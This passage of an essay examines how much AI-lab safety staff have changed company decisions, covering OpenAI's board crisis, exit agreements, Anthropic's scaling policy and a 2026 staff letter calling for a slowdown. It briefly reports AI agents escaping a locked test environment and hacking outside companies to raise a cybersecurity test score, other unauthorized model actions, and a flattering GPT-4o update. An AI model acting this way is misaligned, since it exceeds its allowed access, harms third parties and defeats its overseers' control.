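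The attempt may have left the directors' successors with less control over the company. Tech Brew, summarizing a 2026 New Yorker investigation, reports that Altman's allies came to fill the board and that the inquiry into the allegations against him produced no written report. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. However, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano later joined the board.

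Sutskever now thinks the directors rushed the process because they were inexperienced. A better-prepared board might have been able to uphold its decision, perhaps by explaining it to the staff. But the directors' legal power to dismiss Altman gave them little control once nearly all the employees were ready to follow him. Someone offered a seat on such a board would need to know who would stay at the company if she voted to dismiss its chief executive.

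### Computing power that never arrived

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. A safety lead who had won such a promise could reasonably have thought she had changed how the company used its most valuable resource.

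OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to unnamed sources quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Quartz also reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The promise covered four years, so a slow start alone would not have broken it, and a company short of chips might have meant to catch up later. But Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, ten months after announcing it. The team's leaders, like the engineers at Thiokol, had only temporarily persuaded their managers.

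Leike said publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Goldman (2024) reports that in the same posts he told the remaining staff, "I believe you can 'ship' the cultural change that's needed." He had not been able to make that change himself while co-leading a team backed by a public promise.

By August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Later that year OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, and about half its members left the company instead of taking other jobs there. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left that October after difficulties over what he could publish. Fortune (2024) notes that Altman had earlier criticized Toner, then a director, for co-authoring a safety paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI.

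OpenAI has continued to hire for safety. In February 2026 it recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, and Altman said the hire would let him "sleep better tonight". The hire should reassure others only if Altman would postpone a launch when Scandinaro objected.

### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign when he left that spring. He expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

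Vox published the terms on May 17. Altman apologized the next day and called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI promised never to cancel vested equity and began releasing former employees from the agreements.

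This was an unusually quick procedural change. The press deserves much of the credit, since OpenAI gave way only after the story came out, but Vox depended on people who had seen the agreements and were willing to talk about them. The company also gave up very little, because by Altman's account it had never used the clause, and enforcing it in public would have helped its critics. Kokotajlo's success is therefore not good evidence that a similar exposure would make a company give up a profitable product.

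### Releases that staff delayed or altered

Insiders have affected a few releases. In 2019 OpenAI at first published only a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Jack Clark, then its policy director, was among those who defended the decision. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since GPT-2 was not a product, and the delay brought it a lot of publicity.

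Anthropic gave up more when it held back Claude in 2022, because ChatGPT took the market first. Its leaders made that decision, so it shows what founders can do but is little evidence of their staff's influence.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic had promised these safeguards for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it couldn't rule this out for Opus 4. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop these defenses.

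Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy from inside the company, has described in unusual detail how this worked. Blocking dangerous requests required help from many teams that had other priorities, and some of their members doubted the danger. The teams had to build the classifiers into working products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and rule on requests for exemptions. Because the company had publicly declared the goal, anyone who obstructed it could expect colleagues to object. Anthropic also published a report on the safeguards, and staff who wanted to loosen a safeguard would hear that they'd have to explain the change in the next edition.

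Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort. He has an obvious interest in thinking well of the policy, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. It would let a procedural change influence many later decisions without anyone having to win a new argument each time. For a junior employee, helping to write such a rule may be more promising than trying to stop a launch.

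In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers thought that an update to its GPT-4o model felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its other tests looked good, then withdrew it within days after users complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision, and said that concerns about a model's behavior could block future launches.

### How Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy

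In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that language on February 24, 2026. Under version 3.0, it keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but many of the more demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry.

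Anthropic gave several reasons:

- It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It also couldn't show that the risk was high, and slower studies finished only after stronger models had come out.
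- Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report from the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

An executive also argued that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

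Karnofsky pushed for the rewrite for about a year, then led it, and he takes significant responsibility for the result. He is probably the clearest example of one employee changing an AI developer's safety policy in 2026, and many people who care about safety think he made it worse. Few employees are in a comparable position. He had helped METR develop the original idea, the policy was his main job, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

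One of his arguments for the change is about honesty. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but a strict rule can clearly tempt a company to avoid the finding that would trigger the rule.

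Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. One said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thinks there is at least some truth in such complaints but has seen few specific examples. Anyone who joined Anthropic because they expected it to pause was relying on a commitment with a loophole, since from 2024 the policy had let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

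Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their frameworks without offering anything in return. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a commitment it wouldn't keep. If they are right that a pause was unlikely, the rewrite changed Anthropic's documents more than its behavior. Karnofsky helped remove the most important constraint on the company if it would otherwise have paused.

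Chris Painter of METR saw an early draft and thought it showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him.

The new version also requires risk reports every three to six months, covering public models and internal ones that Anthropic considers significantly more dangerous. The reports must explain why the company went ahead with a model. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier developer that does this in a structured way. But Anthropic still writes the reports, chooses most of its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

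The company can also change the rules again whenever it likes, so an employee who gets a safeguard into them has to keep defending it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions to version 3.0 between April and July 2026.

### The resignations of February 2026

Two researchers resigned from different companies on February 9, 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, left Anthropic with a letter warning that the world was in peril. According to Business Today (2026), he wrote that humanity was approaching "a threshold where our wisdom must grow" along with its power. He quoted poets and accused nobody. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) describes the letter as a moral resignation rather than whistleblowing, which seems right. If he wasn't trying to change Anthropic by leaving, he shouldn't be judged by its failure to change.

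Sharma also listed his achievements at Anthropic. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public 'World In Peril' Warning*, they included defenses against AI-assisted biological attacks, which Anthropic put into use, and one of the first safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). Anthropic now counts some of the changes he helped to make as successes.

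Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, and left because it had started showing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that people tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they think it has no ulterior motive. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's stated principles but worried that later ones might not, because advertising gives the company a strong incentive to override its own rules.

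She proposed alternatives, such as using profits from some customers to pay for others, or having an independent trust control users' data. That same week, Altman defended the ads as a way to serve people who can't afford a subscription. OpenAI has not announced any change in response to her resignation.

### Who tells these stories

People who resign get more attention than people who stay. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views, Sharma's drew about 1 million, and Jacob Coxon's, in September 2026, drew more than 100 million, according to Fortune (2026). An employee who stays and persuades her manager to repeat a test has no comparable news to post, and she may be barred by contract from mentioning it.

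Even a large success can be invisible to outsiders. If a company hasn't announced a launch date, they can't tell that an employee's objection delayed the launch. The employee also has good reason to keep quiet about it, because an executive who reads that she forced him to back down may not listen to her again. She may even have let him think the delay was his own idea.

People who resign in protest are unlikely to be typical, because those who get what they ask for have less reason to leave. Suppose 200 people work on safety at a company, of whom 60 have changed an important decision and 140 have tried and failed. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second resign publicly, only three of the 31 who resign will have changed a decision. A reader who relied on their accounts would put the success rate at about 10%, when it is 30%.

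Current employees are no more neutral than former employees, who may want to believe that they were right to leave. Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI employee who testified in Musk's lawsuit, acknowledged holding a stake in the company worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). People in his position have an obvious reason to believe that their company is doing well, though that doesn't make his testimony false.

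The people who collect these accounts also choose which ones to present. According to Fortune (2025), two watchdog groups compiled *The OpenAI Files* from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' reports to question the company's commitment to safety. Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness because her evidence helped their case, and OpenAI's lawyers then got her to say that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own AI company. Anthropic chose its own examples when it announced what its policy had achieved.

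This does not mean that hidden successes outnumber hidden failures. When an employee asks for a delay, is refused and goes back to work, outsiders are as unlikely to learn of it as when the request is granted. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also kept former staff from describing failures.

### How much of this was course change

The table covers attempts by individuals, teams and directors, and leaves out the open letter that AI staff signed in July 2026 and what followed it.

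| Attempt | Result | Size | How long it lasted | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff urging caution over GPT-2, 2019 | Release in stages | Decision | Nine months | It brought publicity and delayed no product |
| Amodei and colleagues founding Anthropic, 2021 | No visible change at OpenAI; frameworks spread elsewhere | Procedural | Frameworks remain, Anthropic's without its pause commitment | METR and governments wanted them too |
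| Anthropic's leaders holding back Claude, 2022 | Later release | Decision | Until March 2023 | The company may not have been ready |
| OpenAI's directors dismissing Altman, 2023 | Altman removed, then reinstated | Decision | Five days | Staff and investors forced the reversal |
| Superalignment's leaders seeking computing power, 2023 | A promise, mostly unfulfilled | Decision, on paper | Ten months | A chip shortage may explain part of the failure |
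| Kokotajlo refusing OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | OpenAI dropped the terms | Procedural | No known reversal | Press exposure |
| Anthropic's safety staff applying the scaling policy, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 released with stricter safeguards | Decision | Safeguards still required | Fear of a scandal or lawsuit |
| Testers doubting a GPT-4o update, 2025 | Overruled, then a new launch rule | Procedural | Unknown | Users' complaints |
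| Karnofsky rewriting the scaling policy, 2025–26 | Pause commitment dropped, risk reports added | Procedural | In force, with later revisions | Pressure from competitors |
| Hitzig resigning over advertisements, 2026 | No known change | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

None of the ten attempts produced a lasting course change at the company where it began. The directors came closest, with a change that lasted five days. One of the ten, the founding of Anthropic, might count as a course change for the industry, but its founders achieved that by leaving OpenAI.

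Neither figure is a base rate, because nobody has the full list of attempts. Ten would be a small sample even if it were random. If 26% of all attempts changed a company's course, a random sample of ten would contain no successes about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The rows also overlap, since the 2025 safeguards came from a policy that Anthropic's founders adopted in 2023 and Karnofsky later rewrote.

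Counting people instead of attempts would probably give a much lower figure. Hundreds of people have held safety jobs at these companies, and most had no known part in any of the ten cases. Some may have changed a decision without outsiders hearing about it. Others tried and failed without outsiders knowing, and many probably never tried to stop a launch.

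## What collective action by AI staff changed in 2026

An executive can easily overrule one employee who objects to a launch. In 2026, more than a thousand people at competing AI developers tried acting together by signing a letter. Within about four months, companies had paused training runs, called for a slowdown and changed their political positions. It is hard to tell how much of this the staff caused, partly because some of the executives they might have been pressuring had also signed the letter.

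### The July letter

On July 28, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) gave a later total of 1,324.

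Of the first 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Among them, 267 did not give their names, so some probably thought that signing was risky.

Signing the letter must have carried little risk at Anthropic, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and the company endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed too. The letter also asked very little of the companies, because an executive could support building the tools for a slowdown without delaying anything.

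On July 21, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman as saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios published the report two days after the letter, so the pause may well have begun before the letter.

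By early September, Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training while it investigated unauthorized actions by its own models. Nolan attributes both companies' pauses partly to growing concern among staff. But the incidents alone would explain the pauses, and they may also have persuaded many people to sign the letter. In that case, the letter and the pauses would have happened around the same time even if neither had affected the other.

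The pauses didn't stop either company from working on stronger models. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model that it called significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

### A resignation, then nine hours in September

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 7. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first stage of training. In a public post, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's had but were locked in a race.

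Other researchers, mostly at OpenAI, had left with similar warnings. Coxon's resignation was unusual because Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported some of Coxon's claims and kept their jobs at Anthropic. Within two days, Representative Lori Trahan said it was past time for Congress to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026).

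On Saturday, September 12, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct.

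In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about the pace, and neither is pressure from staff. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face incident, because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

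Amodei had signed the July letter six weeks before Coxon resigned, so he was already prepared to support slower development in public, although a chief executive might not admit that his employees had pushed him. Coxon's post may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay, which came out five days later. The letter clearly affected the essay's wording, since Amodei took his title from it. Altman used the same phrase.

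Berkowitz suggests other motives. Data centers were unpopular, people were frightened, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress wanted to be seen cracking down. Putting safety first in public may have been the companies' only way to avoid rules they had no part in writing. But some of that fear probably came from Coxon's posts, which Deutscher says drew millions of views within two days. If voters and politicians moved the executives, Coxon deserves a little of the credit for that too.

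The four leaders gave up little by endorsing a slower pace. Amodei made one firm commitment, to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic much like an employee's, but the rest of his plan depended on other companies and governments. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that eleven weeks after the essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

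### OpenAI's political money

Staff can most plausibly claim to have influenced OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who reportedly withdrew his support from Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he and his wife had promised the group $50 million. Some OpenAI researchers criticized the group openly. In August, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that employees' own political donations also went against their leaders' side.

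At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. He called the group "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited the staff. Brockman had also faced a lot of outside criticism, which may also have influenced his decision. But the staff had objected to this particular donation, and he gave his explanation to them, which is better evidence of their influence than exists for anything else that happened that autumn.

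The result was still modest. Brockman was deciding what to do with his own money, and the group had already spent tens of millions of dollars and had other backers, including an investment firm. The election was only five weeks away.

OpenAI's policies changed as well. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports three explanations:

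- Researchers and other employees said they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers.
- An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions.
- People close to the companies said that executives were adapting to political backlash and to scrutiny of safety incidents. They expected some regulation whatever they did, so they tried to shape it.

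None of these sources is neutral. People over-claim credit for joint work, as the married couples did with housework, and the employees may be doing the same. OpenAI has a reason to deny that it gave in to its staff, because admitting it would encourage them to pressure the company again. All three explanations could also be true. An executive who already expects regulation will find it easier to agree with employees who want him to support a bill.

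On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying the three had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. Curi took the firings as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. That may be right, but Curi doesn't report what the three had disclosed or whether they had joined any of the protests. Whatever the reason for the firings, a colleague thinking of sharing an internal document would have noticed them.

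Staff who influence a company's policy can also reduce the company's own influence. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

### Anthropic's delay

Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

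Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company must have decided on the delay before the report appeared, because its spokesperson had already mentioned it to Mills. The report therefore can't have forced the decision, despite the timing.

The fears themselves could still have been a cause. Staff who tell a reporter that training should slow down have probably told their managers too. But there is no public account of anyone at Anthropic asking for this delay and being refused or heeded. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

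Readers of that post offered other explanations. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that Chinese developers had fallen behind, which would make a delay less damaging. A third doubted that the company would fake a pause, because someone inside would blow the whistle. If executives expect that too, employees can deter a company from breaking its word without doing anything.

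Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects on alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), which would be harder to explain as ordinary scheduling. It announced the delay and the staff moves 11 days after its stock market debut (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A company with new shareholders has some reason to avoid announcing a delay that isn't real.

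### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The group used its model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. In the version with the delay, one pretraining run starts six weeks late, but research and development continue. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas on existing models, so the run that starts in January can use methods that nobody had in November. In the model, this recovers about 93% to 95% of the delay, leaving a loss of 2 to 3 days out of 42.

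Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to slow AI progress more than the six-week delay to pretraining. That delay happens once, while the wait would apply to every new model, so each model would start helping to build the next one later. If developers kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

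Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, delayed it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

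These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they measure only dates. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing its models, that could matter a great deal without changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. The 2-to-3-day figure also covers only the late start of pretraining, not any slowdown from moving 100 people to other work.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead while barely postponing the danger. An employee who had persuaded Anthropic to wait could truthfully say that she had changed one of its most important decisions, but by this estimate she would have delayed the danger by less than a week.

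### Separating the causes

The table compares the evidence for staff influence with the best alternative explanation for each outcome.

| Outcome | Size | Evidence that staff caused it | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses, summer | Decision | Weak: the letter came after the first incident | Security incidents |
| Leaders' calls for a slowdown, September | Mostly words, plus Anthropic's promise on evaluators | Moderate for the wording and timing, weak for the substance | Faster progress, the incidents and fear of regulation |
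| Brockman's second $25 million | Decision, by one person | Strong | Criticism from outside |
| OpenAI's support for two state bills | Decision | Moderate: employees say so | Regulation looked inevitable |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Decision | Weak: nobody has described a request | The executives' own views |

None of the five is yet a course change. The calls for a slowdown could lead to one if the companies accept binding limits.

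Comparing companies gives a little evidence about whether staff pressure works. Musk endorsed the slowdown, though very few of his employees can have signed the letter on the first day, when at most 18 signatories worked anywhere other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A leader could therefore join the call without a visible campaign by his staff. Anthropic had by far the most signatories and was the company that postponed a major training run. Staff pressure could explain this, but so could safety-minded founders hiring safety-minded people, with both then wanting to slow down.

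Many signatures don't guarantee a result. In 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. At the time, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

One sufficient cause can also make others redundant. If the Hugging Face incident was enough to make OpenAI pause, the staff's counterfactual influence on the pause was zero, however loudly they were asking for it. If OpenAI backed the California bill only because its staff, its lawyers and the polls all favored it, then each of the three was necessary. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these happened, and the people inside may not know either.

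### Why some researchers can push

Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity. AI developers need highly specialized scientists to keep improving their models, and very few people are good enough. In 2025, competition for them raised some pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also let researchers argue about AI in public. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must now put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

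This is Hirschman's point that exit strengthens voice, applied to what Curi calls a "small cadre" of people who could take years to replace.

An ordinary recruit is not in that position. If the company could hire the runner-up within two months, her threat to leave is worth about two months of her work. Employees who are easy to replace individually can still have power if enough of them act together, as when more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft in 2023. But she would be wrong to conclude from this that employees in general have that much power, because it took nearly the whole company, and the staff were trying to bring back a chief executive who wanted to return.

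A recruit may have more leverage before she takes a job. Amodei says he asks people who accept an offer from Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and likes the idea, but notes that candidates might praise a practice just to seem a good fit at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice helps with recruiting.

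The story also suits Amodei, whose strategy depends on rivals copying Anthropic. If it is true, though, a few ordinary candidates can use one honest email to change a procedure at companies they never join, without spending years building up standing.

AI researchers may not stay scarce, since a company that can rely on AI for its research will have less to fear from a researcher who walks out. Staff who count on this leverage probably have more of it now than they will in two years.

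### What one signer can claim

The simplest way to credit each signer is to divide the result equally. Suppose the July letter alone caused Anthropic's delay, which it almost certainly didn't, and the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by two and a half days. Each of the 1,324 signers would then have contributed just under three minutes.

One signature matters only if the letter would have failed without it, so equal shares don't measure counterfactual influence. No one knows how many signatures it took for executives and reporters to take the letter seriously. If any number from 1 to 2,000 was equally likely, the chance that a particular signature made the difference is 1 in 2,000. If being taken seriously gave the letter a 10% chance of changing an important decision, a signer's chance of having changed that decision by signing is 1 in 20,000.

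Someone who counts the letter as a reason for having taken the job should lower her figure again, because whoever would have been hired instead might also have signed. That is quite likely at Anthropic, where 533 people signed on the first day. If the chance is one half, her figure falls to 1 in 40,000.

If enough is at stake, even a chance that small could make signing worthwhile, because it takes only a few minutes. The same chance does very little to justify a career, which takes years and may add to the danger.

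Some signers can claim much more. The people who wrote the letter and collected the names made everyone else's signature possible. Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed and are now working on how a slowdown could operate. In November, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Each developer would agree not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives Anthropic's own figures and describes three drawbacks of using this measure for a limit. If the companies adopt something like Pachocki's proposal, the two men will have had a large part in it, but they could have done the same work without signing the letter.

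## Estimating one's own influence and deciding on it

Someone with a job offer from an AI developer needs to estimate how much influence she would have there. The records of regulators, diplomats and AI staff show roughly how often other people succeeded. She also has to decide how much to trust her own sense of what she could do.

### Why the people who join overestimate

People who join to have influence will on average overestimate how much they will have, even if nobody is biased. The people who join are the ones with the highest estimates, and high estimates are more likely than low ones to be too high.

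In a hypothetical large group, each person could take such a job. Their true influence follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each person estimates her own influence, and the errors follow a separate bell curve with the same mean and variance, so as many people guess too low as too high. Everyone whose estimate is above 1 joins.

The variances of true influence and error add up to 2, so the estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.41. About 24% of the group have estimates above 1 and join. Their average estimate is 1.83. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from true differences and half from error, so the joiners' average true influence is only half their average estimate, or 0.92.

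About 88% of the people who joined overestimated their influence, and 55% had an influence below 1, the level they thought would justify joining. The people who stayed out underestimated theirs on average, at −0.58 when it was really −0.29. About a third of the people whose true influence was above 1 stayed out.

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that this overestimation happens whenever people choose the option with the best estimate. Suppose someone compares three companies where she would have no influence, and the errors in her estimates of her influence have a standard deviation of 1. Her highest estimate will be 0.85 on average.

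If the companies really differ, she will be less disappointed, but only a little less when the differences are small, and she can pick the best company and still expect too much from it. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their article, which had understated this disappointment. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, a person picks the best option 73% of the time but overestimates the option she chose by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as they first reported.

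Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, had already made a similar argument about people who start with different beliefs. Each person chooses the action she thinks most likely to succeed, so she is more likely to choose an action if she has overestimated its chances. The same process leads people to expect to outperform others, to be too sure of their estimates, to overestimate their control, and to credit their successes to their own choices but blame their failures on circumstances. Psychologists have found all of these errors. In Van den Steen's model they arise without vanity, so someone who has honestly looked for vanity in herself and found none may still be overestimating her influence. An Anthropic employee and a campaigner against Anthropic could each reasonably think that the other overestimates their own chances.

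Experience may not correct this overestimate, and can even lead people to underestimate themselves. Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, modeled people who learn about their own ability without bias, in work where effort achieves more for those with more ability. On average, they end up underconfident if working harder makes their results steadier or doesn't affect how much they vary, and overconfident if it makes the results vary enough. Careful work on a test probably makes the result steadier, while fighting a launch could go very well or very badly. If so, an employee might learn to underrate her tests and overrate her campaigns, though this is only a guess about how the model applies to such jobs.

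### How to correct an estimate

Smith and Winkler recommend combining an estimate with what one already knew about such options. In the bell-curve example, that means halving the estimate. If everyone did this before deciding, only about 8% of the group would join, and their actual influence would average 1.32, as they expected.

The right correction depends on how noisy the estimate is. The share to keep is the variance of true influence divided by that variance plus the variance of the errors. When both variances are 1, the share is a half. If the variance of the errors rises to 9, the share falls to a tenth. A researcher can probably estimate how many tests she will build much better than how many executives she will persuade, so she should correct the second estimate more.

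Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, proposed a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average accordingly.

For the fourth step, they suggest estimating how often one could tell which of two cases would turn out better. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives a rough measure of accuracy. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, but similar books average 4,000. He thinks he could rank two manuscripts correctly 80% of the time, so his accuracy is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If he could do no better than a coin toss, he should predict 4,000 for every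 book.

One objection is that this procedure will almost never predict an exceptional result, and some recruits are exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a forecaster can pick out a few exceptional cases only by wrongly picking many others as well.

### One recruit's estimate

This example and its figures are invented to illustrate the method. A recruit has an offer from a frontier AI developer to design tests for dangerous behavior. She wants to estimate the chance that, within three years, at least one important decision will go differently than it would have if the runner-up had taken the job. Before looking at any records, she writes down 30%.

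She uses formal objections at the US nuclear regulator as her reference class. Between 4% and 25% of them changed an important decision. She picks 5%, near the lower end, because her employer will be racing its competitors. She expects to make four serious objections, but people overestimate how often they will object, so she assumes two.

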